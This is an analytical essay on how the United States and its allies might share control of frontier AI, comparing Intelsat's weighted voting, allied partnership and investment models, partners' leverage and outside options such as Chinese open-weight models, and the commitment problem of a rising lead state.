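The plan takes its American majority and special majorities from Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961 without consulting allies. He wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which would probably have served mainly rich countries.

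Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, was formed on 1 February 1963. COMSAT (1978), its anniversary booklet, describes the company as a privately owned corporation with a mandate from Congress to set up the satellite system with foreign organisations. The telephone and telegraph carriers held six of the 15 board seats, the public shareholders held six, and the President appointed the other three directors.

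#### The interim terms of 1964

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. Their aim, stated in the preamble, was "a single global commercial communications satellite system" (*Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series, 1966).

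Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii, and this raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, with every founder giving up the same proportion, and the United States could never fall below 50.5%. Other histories often give the starting share as 61%, which fits that floor better:

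61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6
60.1 × 0.83 ≈ 49.9

The United States had a permanent majority and could block anything. For 14 kinds of important decision, however, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for decisions on launches, contracts, budgets and satellites dropped to 8.5 points, which the three non-European partners could supply on their own.

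This delay changed the balance of power considerably. The Europeans can be treated as one bloc, since they had negotiated as one, and Canada, Japan and Australia as another. For the first 60 days, Europe had a veto, because the only winning coalitions were the United States with Europe, and all three together. The United States and Europe were critical in both, so each had an index of 50%, and the smaller bloc had none. After 60 days, Europe lost its veto because the United States could also win with the smaller bloc alone. The United States' index rose to 60%, and the two blocs had 20% each. The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, and under this rule they could be useful in that role once the 60 days had passed.

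In practice, the members made most of their decisions unanimously. The voting record doesn't show whether this was because the Americans compromised to avoid close votes or because the partners didn't bother to oppose what they could only delay.

#### Comsat as manager

The United States also influenced decisions before they came to a vote. Comsat cast the American votes on the governing committee and managed the system for Intelsat. It awarded the development contracts, and it had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the interim agreement existed. The *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) record that Comsat acted for Intelsat, with the committee's authority, in all the standard agreements that allotted satellite capacity to users.

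A manager of this kind knows more than the members who supervise it. It can decide which options they see and how long they have to consider them. An AI project would probably give its contractor an even greater advantage, because the engineers who train a model learn what it can do before any government does. If the contractor were an American company under American law, the lead state might find out before the other members, an advantage that the treaty's voting shares would not reflect.

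#### The 1971 agreements

The allies accepted the terms of 1964 partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a promise to renegotiate later, when they would be in a stronger position. The Americans agreed but tried to delay the talks. They were willing to lose influence later if they could make the early choices, above all the choice of satellite. They wanted satellites in high orbits that stay above the same point on the Earth, because these could serve developing countries with simpler ground stations, and their choice prevailed.

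The new talks opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis of the final text. The conference agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. The United States could still block decisions that needed two-thirds of the vote, but it could no longer pass anything alone. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

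A member's use of the satellites still determined its votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system. In the 1971 text that the Japanese space agency JAXA publishes, each governor's voting share equals the part of a member's investment that comes from that use. The agreements also set up an Assembly of Parties in which every country had one vote.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its weighted board is gone, but the assembly, where members vote as equals, survives in ITSO, the intergovernmental organisation that remained. ITSO no longer owns the satellites. The assembly decides matters of substance by two-thirds of the countries present and voting, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). In 2007, for example, it used this rule to protect members' rights to orbital positions and radio frequencies.

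### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

In Intelsat, the United States shared formal control of a strategic technology, although it had the money, the rockets and a large enough technical lead to go ahead alone. It accepted rules under which it sometimes needed allied votes, and it later gave up its majority without leaving. The allies reached the interim agreement only two years after Congress passed the 1962 act, which suggests that a small group can move fairly quickly.

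But the reasons for sharing were different. The satellite system was meant in large part to win over other countries, and imposing it on them would have defeated that purpose. The United States also needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations, and to agree on radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote. A company that sells hosted access to an AI model needs much less from its customers' governments. The United States does, though, rely on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, a dependence it did not have with satellites. Forethought expects this to improve the allies' bargaining position.

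The promise to renegotiate may be harder to repeat for AI. In 1964, both sides expected Europe's position to strengthen over time. If AI helps to build better AI, the leading state could pull further ahead, and it would then have little reason to accept a smaller vote. The "Intelsat for AGI" treaty would postpone the permanent arrangements to as late as five years after AGI is developed, or 2045 if that came sooner. The most important decisions could be made while partners still had the weak votes they had accepted in the hope of stronger ones.

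Armed forces could keep their secret communications on separate satellites, which left Intelsat mostly commercial. A general AI model that answers customers may also be able to plan a cyberattack or design a weapon, so Washington would probably claim national security over a much larger part of an AI project than it did with Intelsat. Even for Intelsat, American arms-export rules made it hard to obtain technical information from military systems.

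Intelsat also lost its monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, and domestic and regional systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s. The harm to Intelsat was mostly lost customers. A rival frontier project would do more damage to an AGI project, because the argument for giving that project a monopoly is that it would have time to slow down when the technology became dangerous.

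### Belfield's partnership without votes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier models together. He considers having the governments decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by contributions, as at the World Bank. Each option risks deadlock or a vote that the United States loses, and he doubts that Washington would accept that risk. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions itself, after notifying and consulting the others.

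Belfield's proposal is the simplest kind of hub, because every decision is reserved. It follows the F-35 programme, including its tiers of partners. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Users in partner countries could reach the finished models through a central service, or licensed organisations there could receive the weights if their security was good enough.

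Belfield argues that allies would still have influence because they could raise objections, settle some terms before joining, and leave, so the project would have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. He also expects a joint project to be safer than a national one, because its managers would have to explain their plans and evidence to people outside their own hierarchy. His rankings, which are based on judgement rather than measurement, place the allied partnership above private and purely national projects on legitimacy and safety but last on feasibility.

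A partner's threat to leave is strongest before it has paid. After that, its money is in buildings and chips on American soil, and it may lose that investment if it leaves. Belfield's plan helps by expanding the project in stages, starting with a pilot and deciding on a new cluster every year or two, so partners could refuse the next payment if Washington had ignored them. They would have the most influence when those decisions were made and little in between, when a government might suddenly decide to deploy or withdraw a model.

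This plan and "Intelsat for AGI" differ less than they seem to. On ordinary questions, the 52% share gives the United States the same power that Belfield would give it openly. The weighted vote makes a difference only on major decisions, and only if the treaty includes the founders' agreement. Belfield's version is better in one respect, since it doesn't mislead anyone about who decides.

### Open global investment

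In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more companies could develop AGI under a host government's regulation, with shares open to investors from all over the world, including foreign governments and even rivals. Bostrom says the present situation already partly resembles this. He offers the idea for comparison with others and does not claim great confidence in it.

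He illustrates the American version with a company called AGI Corp. Any one country might be able to own up to about 20% of it. The shares could come in classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI might be the only ones allowed to buy the stronger classes. Profit and control can then diverge widely. Suppose the company issued 90 shares of the weakest class, nine of the middle class and one of the strongest:

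(90 × 1) + (9 × 10) + (1 × 1,000) = 1,180 votes

The owner of the strongest share would receive 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes, while a foreign fund with 20 of the weakest shares would receive 20% of the profits and less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers for votes per share are only examples. He hopes that profits and votes would both be widely spread, but founders and governments would have a reason to keep the strongest shares.

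Shareholders would vote on how the company behaves. The host government would not take part in that vote, but it could forbid a product or stop the development of more advanced models until they met its safety standards. Bostrom calls this a kind of "dual veto" because a project would need the support of both the company and the government. The company's board and voting shareholders would hold its veto collectively, so a partner state would share in it only in proportion to its votes. Existing law could further reduce a partner state's influence, since an American committee reviews foreign investments and can limit investors' voting rights and access to information.

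Bostrom's main argument for shares is that property rights are older and better tested than any new AI institution. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later statute. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to resist seizure. He adds that anyone with money to invest could take part, while a nationalised American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population.

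This argument seems persuasive for the profits but much less so for access to the models. When the Commerce Department suspended two Claude models in June 2026, a Canadian investor in Anthropic would have kept their shares but lost the use of Fable 5 that evening. For a government worried about its hospitals or cyber defences, compensation or a dividend would be a poor substitute for the model. Bostrom accepts that small investors in poor countries would have hardly any votes, but he thinks they would have even less influence in most realistic alternatives.

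### Votes when the data centres are American

All of these votes work only if the lead state respects the result. If the data centres are on American soil, American officials can enter them, and no partner can stop them by force. To reduce this danger, Forethought's plan would put only half of the project's computing power in the United States, let the leaders of every founder shut the data centres down, and divide the encrypted weights among the founders. The draft treaty keeps the division of computing power but leaves out the other two safeguards.

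A sceptic could conclude that formal votes would not constrain the United States, which would obey them when it agreed with them and ignore them when the stakes were high. The draft treaty supports this view because it does not mention export law. Even if the members voted to deploy a model everywhere, the Commerce Secretary could still forbid its American operator to serve foreigners. The United States would then have a reserved decision that appears nowhere in the voting rules.

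A vote still gives partners more protection than a right to be consulted, even if the United States could override it. A partner that is only consulted has no clear complaint when Washington ignores its advice, whereas overriding a vote would break a promise in full view of Congress, the courts, the company and the other partners. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the project would also own the models, so a contractor that ran one against the members' decision would be using someone else's property. An American company might hesitate to do that without a clear legal order. A vote also gives partners a reason to demand the test results and forecasts they need to cast it.

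Intelsat is some evidence that a dominant state will accept such rules. American companies controlled its management and American rockets launched its satellites, yet the United States sought allied agreement and accepted the 40% cap. But the United States needed its partners' cooperation every day, because a satellite link has a ground station at each end. It would not need such cooperation for a training run in Texas once the chips had arrived.

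Votes therefore help partners restrain an American release more than they help them gain access that Washington refuses. If the treaty had included the founders' agreement, any four founders could have withheld consent to the launch of a model like Fable 5, and the United States might well have respected their decision. But no voting rule in these plans would have let them restore the model after Washington had withdrawn it.

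Moving data centres abroad would give partners a power that does not depend on votes, since a host government can close a site on its own territory. Each partner's power would be small, though. If the eight other founders shared their half of the computing power equally, each could shut down only about 6% of the total. If all eight closed their sites together, the United States would still have the other half.

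## What each side gives, and when partners look elsewhere

Partners cannot restore access by vote if Washington withdraws it, so their bargaining power depends mostly on what they supply that the United States needs and on how well they could manage without American models.

### What each side supplies

The lead state supplies advanced chips, access to frontier models and, for its treaty allies, military protection. Partners supply much of what is needed to make the chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Factories in Taiwan make most of the finished AI chips.

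Other partners contribute money, electricity or customers. The UAE has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam where an Australian company plans to run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. Indonesia provides the land and the power. The European Union contributes partly through its market, where public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works.

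Any supplier could withhold its contribution, but some cutoffs would cause harm much sooner than others. The times below are rough estimates based on how long stocks and installed equipment last.

| Contribution | Main suppliers | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to frontier models | United States | Within hours |
| Advanced AI chips | American designers, Taiwanese factories | Within months, because installed chips keep working but expansion stops |
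| Memory, wafers and chemicals | South Korea, Japan, Europe | Within weeks or months, as factories use up their stocks |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Within months for spare parts and servicing, and a year or more for new machines |
| Electricity and sites | Host countries | At once, but only for the data centres there |
| Capital | Gulf states, Japan, other investors | When the next project needs funding |
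| Markets | European Union and other large buyers | Gradually, as revenue falls |
| Military protection | United States | In a crisis, or as soon as an adversary doubts it |

The United States can hurt a partner within hours, while most partners would need weeks or months to hurt the United States. They would also find it harder to hurt only the United States. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing its lithography machines, the factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, and then everyone who buys their chips, including the Dutch. Washington could also retaliate, since its export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings expects that even a cautious coalition of middle powers might face tariffs, licence conditions on chips, or pressure through its members' security ties with the United States.

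A supplier that uses its leverage may lose it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The same could happen to the lead state. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes them reluctant to cut off foreign customers. But the June order showed that the government could overrule them.

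### Leicht's case for mutual leverage

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that the United States and its allies should rebuild their alliances on mutual technological dependence. He wrote the essay just after Washington announced Pax Silica. He thinks shared values have failed to protect alliances from changes of government, and that even a Democratic administration might hesitate to export its best AI to allies that gave nothing in return. An ally that supplies something the United States needs is better protected, because breaking the deal would hurt both sides. Leicht accepts that such an ally loses the unconditional assurance it used to have.

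He also thinks governments could persuade voters to accept this bargain more easily than a national AI programme, because each country would do more of what it already does well. Germany has little prospect of building a rival to OpenAI, but it could make industrial components with American AI and receive frontier access in exchange. The United States would benefit because the AI race is absorbing so much of its talent and money that it needs allied factories, robotics and semiconductor suppliers more than before.

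Leicht concedes several weaknesses. The United States is trying to rebuild at home the same industries it wants from its allies, so an ally may expect to lose its leverage and hesitate to invest in it. Close cooperation could speed up that loss. If ASML helped American companies make its most advanced machines, the Netherlands would be giving up its advantage. A country with minerals has less to fear because its deposits can't be moved. Leicht also cites reports that Washington had stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy questions. He expects such deals to become harder to defend as AI grows from perhaps 1% of a partner's economy to 20%.

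Other writers accept that the dependence is mutual but want to use it differently. Brookings warns middle powers against using their supply positions to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they hope to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. Liu would spread the leverage among small coalitions of countries with complementary industries. Leicht would leave the United States at the centre and have each ally bargain over its own speciality.

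The June order was a hard test of his argument. Japan and South Korea supplied essential materials and memory, but they lost access to both Claude models along with everyone else. They had real leverage, but it would have taken effect slowly. A halt in memory exports might not have slowed any American data centre in the 18 days the order lasted. Mutual dependence therefore seems better at deterring a permanent exclusion than a sudden interruption, and the interruption may be what a partner's cyber defenders fear most.

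### When a partner should stay

A simple inequality shows how a partner might weigh American access against its alternatives. It stays in the arrangement if:

qA − (1 − q)L − D > O

Here q is the chance that access lasts, A is the value of that access, and L is the loss if the lead state cuts off access. D is the value the partner gives up through its concessions, and O is the value of its outside option. All the values use one scale, on which zero could represent a country that never adopted advanced AI. A country that rebuilt its ministries around a model and then lost access would end up below zero because of the disruption.

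Solving for q gives the lowest chance of lasting access that the partner can accept:

q > (O + D + L) ÷ (A + L)

Suppose that A is 100, L is 60, D is 10 and O is 60. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real country. The partner stays if q exceeds:

(60 + 10 + 60) ÷ (100 + 60) = 130 ÷ 160 ≈ 0.81

If a better alternative raises O to 75, the threshold becomes:

(75 + 10 + 60) ÷ (100 + 60) = 145 ÷ 160 ≈ 0.91

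A partner that was content with an 81% chance of keeping access now wants 91%, although the American offer has not changed. Other changes to the first example have the following effects.

| Change | Lowest acceptable q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| The lead state demands more concessions (D = 20) | 0.88 |
| The partner prepares a backup (L = 20) | 0.75 |
| The backup is also a better alternative (L = 20, O = 75) | 0.88 |
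| The outside option is nearly as good as American access (O = 90) | 1.00, so no promise is enough |

A backup can make a partner more willing to stay, because an interruption would do less damage. A lead state that forbids its partners from keeping a backup or working with its rivals raises both L and D, and must then make a more reliable promise to keep those partners. But a backup good enough to replace American models altogether also raises O, so Washington has some reason to worry about it.

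The inequality represents the choice as all or nothing, but most governments can use American models for some purposes and other models for the rest. It also leaves out the wider alliance. South Korea, for example, might accept a poor deal on AI because it fears that refusing would weaken American military protection.

### National models

Few countries could afford to build a frontier model and then keep up as the frontier advances. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A determined state can always build a model about a year behind the frontier for much less, but the people attacking its networks may have a current one.

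Most national programmes also depend on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners were American. The UAE secured American support for a five-gigawatt AI campus by accepting export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, the kind of concessions that D represents.

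Japan's Noetra project has investment from 44 companies and organisations, but it plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Its roadmap schedules a general model for around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model for around 2030. South Korea is further along. According to its science ministry, the country produced eight of the models the research group Epoch AI listed as notable for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings still ranks the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

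A country with a small budget can run another developer's model on computers it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government work and critical infrastructure. In the inequality, this reduces the loss from a cut-off more than it improves the outside option, because the country still depends on other developers for its next model.

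### The Oxford blueprint

Several mid-sized economies could share the cost of a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It argues that only such a partnership could offer frontier models while protecting its members' sovereignty and keeping the cost manageable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint in November 2025, and the signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists.

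The blueprint projects the following costs, in billions of dollars:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

These projections assume that costs keep growing at past rates, 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. A group of rich countries could afford the 2028 amounts. But a developer also needs several runs, many failed experiments and a large staff, and the training figures leave out staff. The training figures may also be too low, since Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, according to the blueprint's notes.

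The case for feasibility depends largely on computing power that Europe had promised but not built. Abecassis and colleagues expected five EU "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. Brookings now reports that the first is not expected to operate until about mid-2028, and that the EU opened the tender only in July 2026. Together, the five sites would have about 500,000 chips. Colossus 2, a single American installation, already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

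The blueprint also claims that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who were born outside both countries but work for American companies. The project would have to persuade them to move, and the blueprint suggests that high salaries, a responsible mission and access to large computers might attract them. A few might come for the mission, but only if the computers were already in place.

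Its most serious weakness, acknowledged in the notes, is that sufficient computing power in practice means American-produced chips. If the project succeeded, Washington could not withdraw its finished models, but it could refuse to license the chips for the next one. The members would still depend on the United States, but a cutoff would take months or years to hurt them rather than hours, which would be a considerable improvement.

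Brookings recommends a narrower coalition that would share some training and computing but concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport. American platforms are less entrenched there, and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Even this narrower coalition would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American providers. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders. The blueprint also calls for fast decisions and strong management, but leaves the details to the founding members.

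### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers already offer the most practical alternative, because they publish the weights of many of their models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte for each weight, they take up about 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 chips

Serving many users would take far more, but a government could plausibly buy enough for its own essential work. Once the government has a copy of the model, neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw it remotely.

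Kimi K3 was close to the best American models in general ability but clearly behind in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American evaluation on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven of ten. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. The results suggest that O is much higher for a ministry that wants to summarise documents than for an agency that searches for software flaws.

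Price is another attraction. The consultancy Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. But price per token can be misleading, because some cheap models use more tokens to do the same job. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over other frontier models after accounting for its token use and speed. It adds that many customers pay several times as much for closed models, which suggests that switching is costly.

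A partner that relies on these models still depends on China for the next version. Beijing could restrict future releases, perhaps after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Washington could also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 start-up founders and companies urged the administration to keep them available. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawful copies, and the computers to run them, in case a website removes the files. Those copies would not give a partner access to better models released later.

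### Model use after June 2026

Within days of the order, Gordon (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it might help Chinese developers. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* later said that the order's effect on the market had outlasted the order itself. It cites as evidence American companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models' share of those companies' tokens rose from roughly 11% before February to more than 30%, with a peak of 46%.

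Those figures come from a CNBC report, and they don't support the claim. According to the passage Human Progress quotes, the share had exceeded 30% every week since 8 February, four months before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which summarises the same report, gives lower prices as the reason. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' models already accounted for 52% of the tokens it tracked from all users in mid-April.

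*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, used weekly June data from OpenRouter's feed to calculate each developer's share. The last column below is the sum of its figures for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
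| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the order, and Z.ai's rose by more than that. The post concludes that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers. But Z.ai would probably have grown anyway, because it released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. Much of its growth may have come from its Chinese competitors, since the Chinese developers' combined share fell slightly over June. The figures for Z.ai also seem to omit an older model, which the post shows handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

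The share among American companies may have risen later. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% in July. The order could explain some of the difference from CNBC's 46%, but so could new models, lower prices or a different counting method.

Token counts exaggerate the commercial change because the cheapest models process so many tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Fortune also cited a modest shift in data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' payments. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. OpenRouter cautions that its rankings don't measure users or spending. In the week beginning 19 October,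 DeepSeek received 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%.

None of this measures what allied governments did. The most quoted figures cover American companies, and a developer on OpenRouter can change models far more easily than a ministry can. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That may be true, but OpenRouter's totals cannot confirm it. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, former Commerce Department official Saif Khan predicted more cautiously that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

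Users of Chinese models can also remain under American control. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users reach these models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States. A foreign customer of such a company would still depend on a provider under American law. To avoid this, the customer would have to run the model on its own computers or use a host outside American control.

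### China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. According to AI Central, WAICO works on standards, regulatory coordination and helping countries develop their AI capacity. These tasks overlap so little with Pax Silica's that a country can join both without formal contradiction, as Kazakhstan did.

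Wong and colleagues say WAICO presents itself as a champion of emerging economies and accessible AI. That may appeal to governments that could never afford to compete at the frontier. But membership is worth less as an outside option than the models Chinese companies already publish, because anyone can download those without joining. It would become more valuable if China reserved cheap computing, technical help or its best future models for members.

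Whether WAICO is a hub-and-spoke structure depends partly on its voting rules, which Brookings, AI Central, and Wong and colleagues don't describe. Formally, it is one organisation rather than a set of separate bilateral deals. But equal votes would not necessarily give members power over frontier AI. China can restrict its developers under Chinese law, and Kazakhstan could not overrule such a restriction by voting on standards. If members come to rely on Chinese models, chips and data centres, China will be the hub in practice, whatever the charter provides.

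Open weights would make a Chinese hub weaker than the American one because China cannot recall them, but supplying infrastructure could strengthen it. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China can often supply models together with the equipment to run them at little or no cost. She warned that countries could end up with systems incompatible with American ones. Those countries would then have China as their lead state instead of the United States.

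Some governments try to avoid this by dealing with both powers. Singapore and the Philippines are the only members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that have joined Pax Silica, according to Wong and colleagues. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality meant being able to buy chips from both Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Such a policy depends on both suppliers accepting it. The November 2026 licensing rule, for example, made Nvidia's chips harder to obtain for both Malaysia and Singapore.

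### Ariane, Galileo and the time an alternative takes

Europe twice built its own space systems after depending on American ones. In the late 1960s France and West Germany began work on two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to use a European rocket, Europa, but it failed repeatedly, so they had to ask the United States to launch the satellites. Washington agreed on the condition that the two countries used them only for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. American rockets launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

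European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. It first flew in December 1979 and made its first commercial launch in May 1984, carrying an American company's satellite. The condition on Symphonie was one of several causes. France already wanted an independent launcher, and Europa's failures had left Europe without one, but the dispute gave Ariane's supporters a clear example of the risks of dependence. Europe paid for years of development before it had a rocket that could free it from such conditions.

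Building an alternative took longer in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until May 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone led allies and rivals to build alternatives. The European Union approved Galileo's development in March 2002 and launched the first test satellite in December 2005. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and initial services began only in December 2016. The United States had not cut Europe off from GPS in the meantime, but Europe still wanted an alternative despite American promises.

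A joint AI project might move faster than Ariane or Galileo, because data centres take less time to build than a satellite constellation. But a project approved in late 2026 would produce its first model in about 2033 if it took as long as Ariane took to fly, or 2041 at Galileo's pace. Europe could catch up with GPS because GPS changed fairly slowly. The AI frontier moves every few months, so the same delay would leave the project's members much further behind.

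Europe remained allied with the United States while it developed Ariane and Galileo. Europeans kept buying American launches and using GPS while they built their own systems, and many phones now use GPS and Galileo together. Partners in AI could likewise keep their access to American AI for years while they paid for an alternative, and could store an open-weight model to use if that access stopped.

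## How the lead state can be held to its promises

While partners build an alternative to American AI, they depend on American promises of access. Those promises get harder to believe if AI makes the United States stronger, because it will have less to lose each year by breaking them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which others doubt a promise because the state making it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to stop it.

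### Why shifting power undermines a bargain

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why a rising state's promises are hard to trust in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why two governments that know war is costly, and agree on who would probably win, might still fail to settle. One of his answers is that a state whose power is rising can offer generous terms today but cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may therefore fight while its chances are good, even though both sides would do better under a settlement that lasted. This can happen even when the rising state sincerely intends to keep its word, because it may be unable to prove it.

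Fearon also considered bargaining over things that give a state strength, such as strategic territory. A state that gives up such territory will be weaker in the next negotiation, so it may refuse even when the territory has little other value.

Allies are unlikely to go to war over AI, but the same reasoning applies to their cooperation:

1. Partners supply chips, machines and money while the United States cannot easily replace them.
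2. American developers use these to train better models, which may help to design chips, run factories and build the next models.
3. The United States comes to need its partners less.
4. Keeping the promise of access becomes a choice that a president can weigh against other goals.

An invented example shows why a larger payment today may not solve the problem. Suppose that cooperation is worth 100 this year and 1,000 next year, and the United States promises its partners a fifth of each amount, or 220 in total. By next year, however, they will have only enough leverage to secure 20. They should then expect:

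20 + 20 = 40

If the partner states could get 150 by withholding their chips now and building something slower, they would do so, because they would expect only 100 + 20 = 120 from cooperating, even if Washington handed over everything cooperation produced this year. A promise that the United States could not break would give them 220 and leave it with 880, but it has no way to make such a promise.

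The problem is much milder if power shifts slowly. If every new generation of chips still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, partners can punish a broken promise later. The argument depends on whether, and how fast, AI reduces that need.

### The Quebec Agreement and its aftermath

Britain had its own atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, before it joined the American one. On 19 August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed to pool the work. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred each country from using the weapon against a third party without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists doing the same research would exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve arrangements for exchanging information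 about large plants. The United States was paying for most of the plants, so Churchill let its President set the terms for any commercial benefits after the war.

Britain had a veto, at least on paper, over American use of the atomic bomb. According to the US State Department's published records, the United States needed Britain's agreement before it used the bomb in 1945, and Britain gave it.

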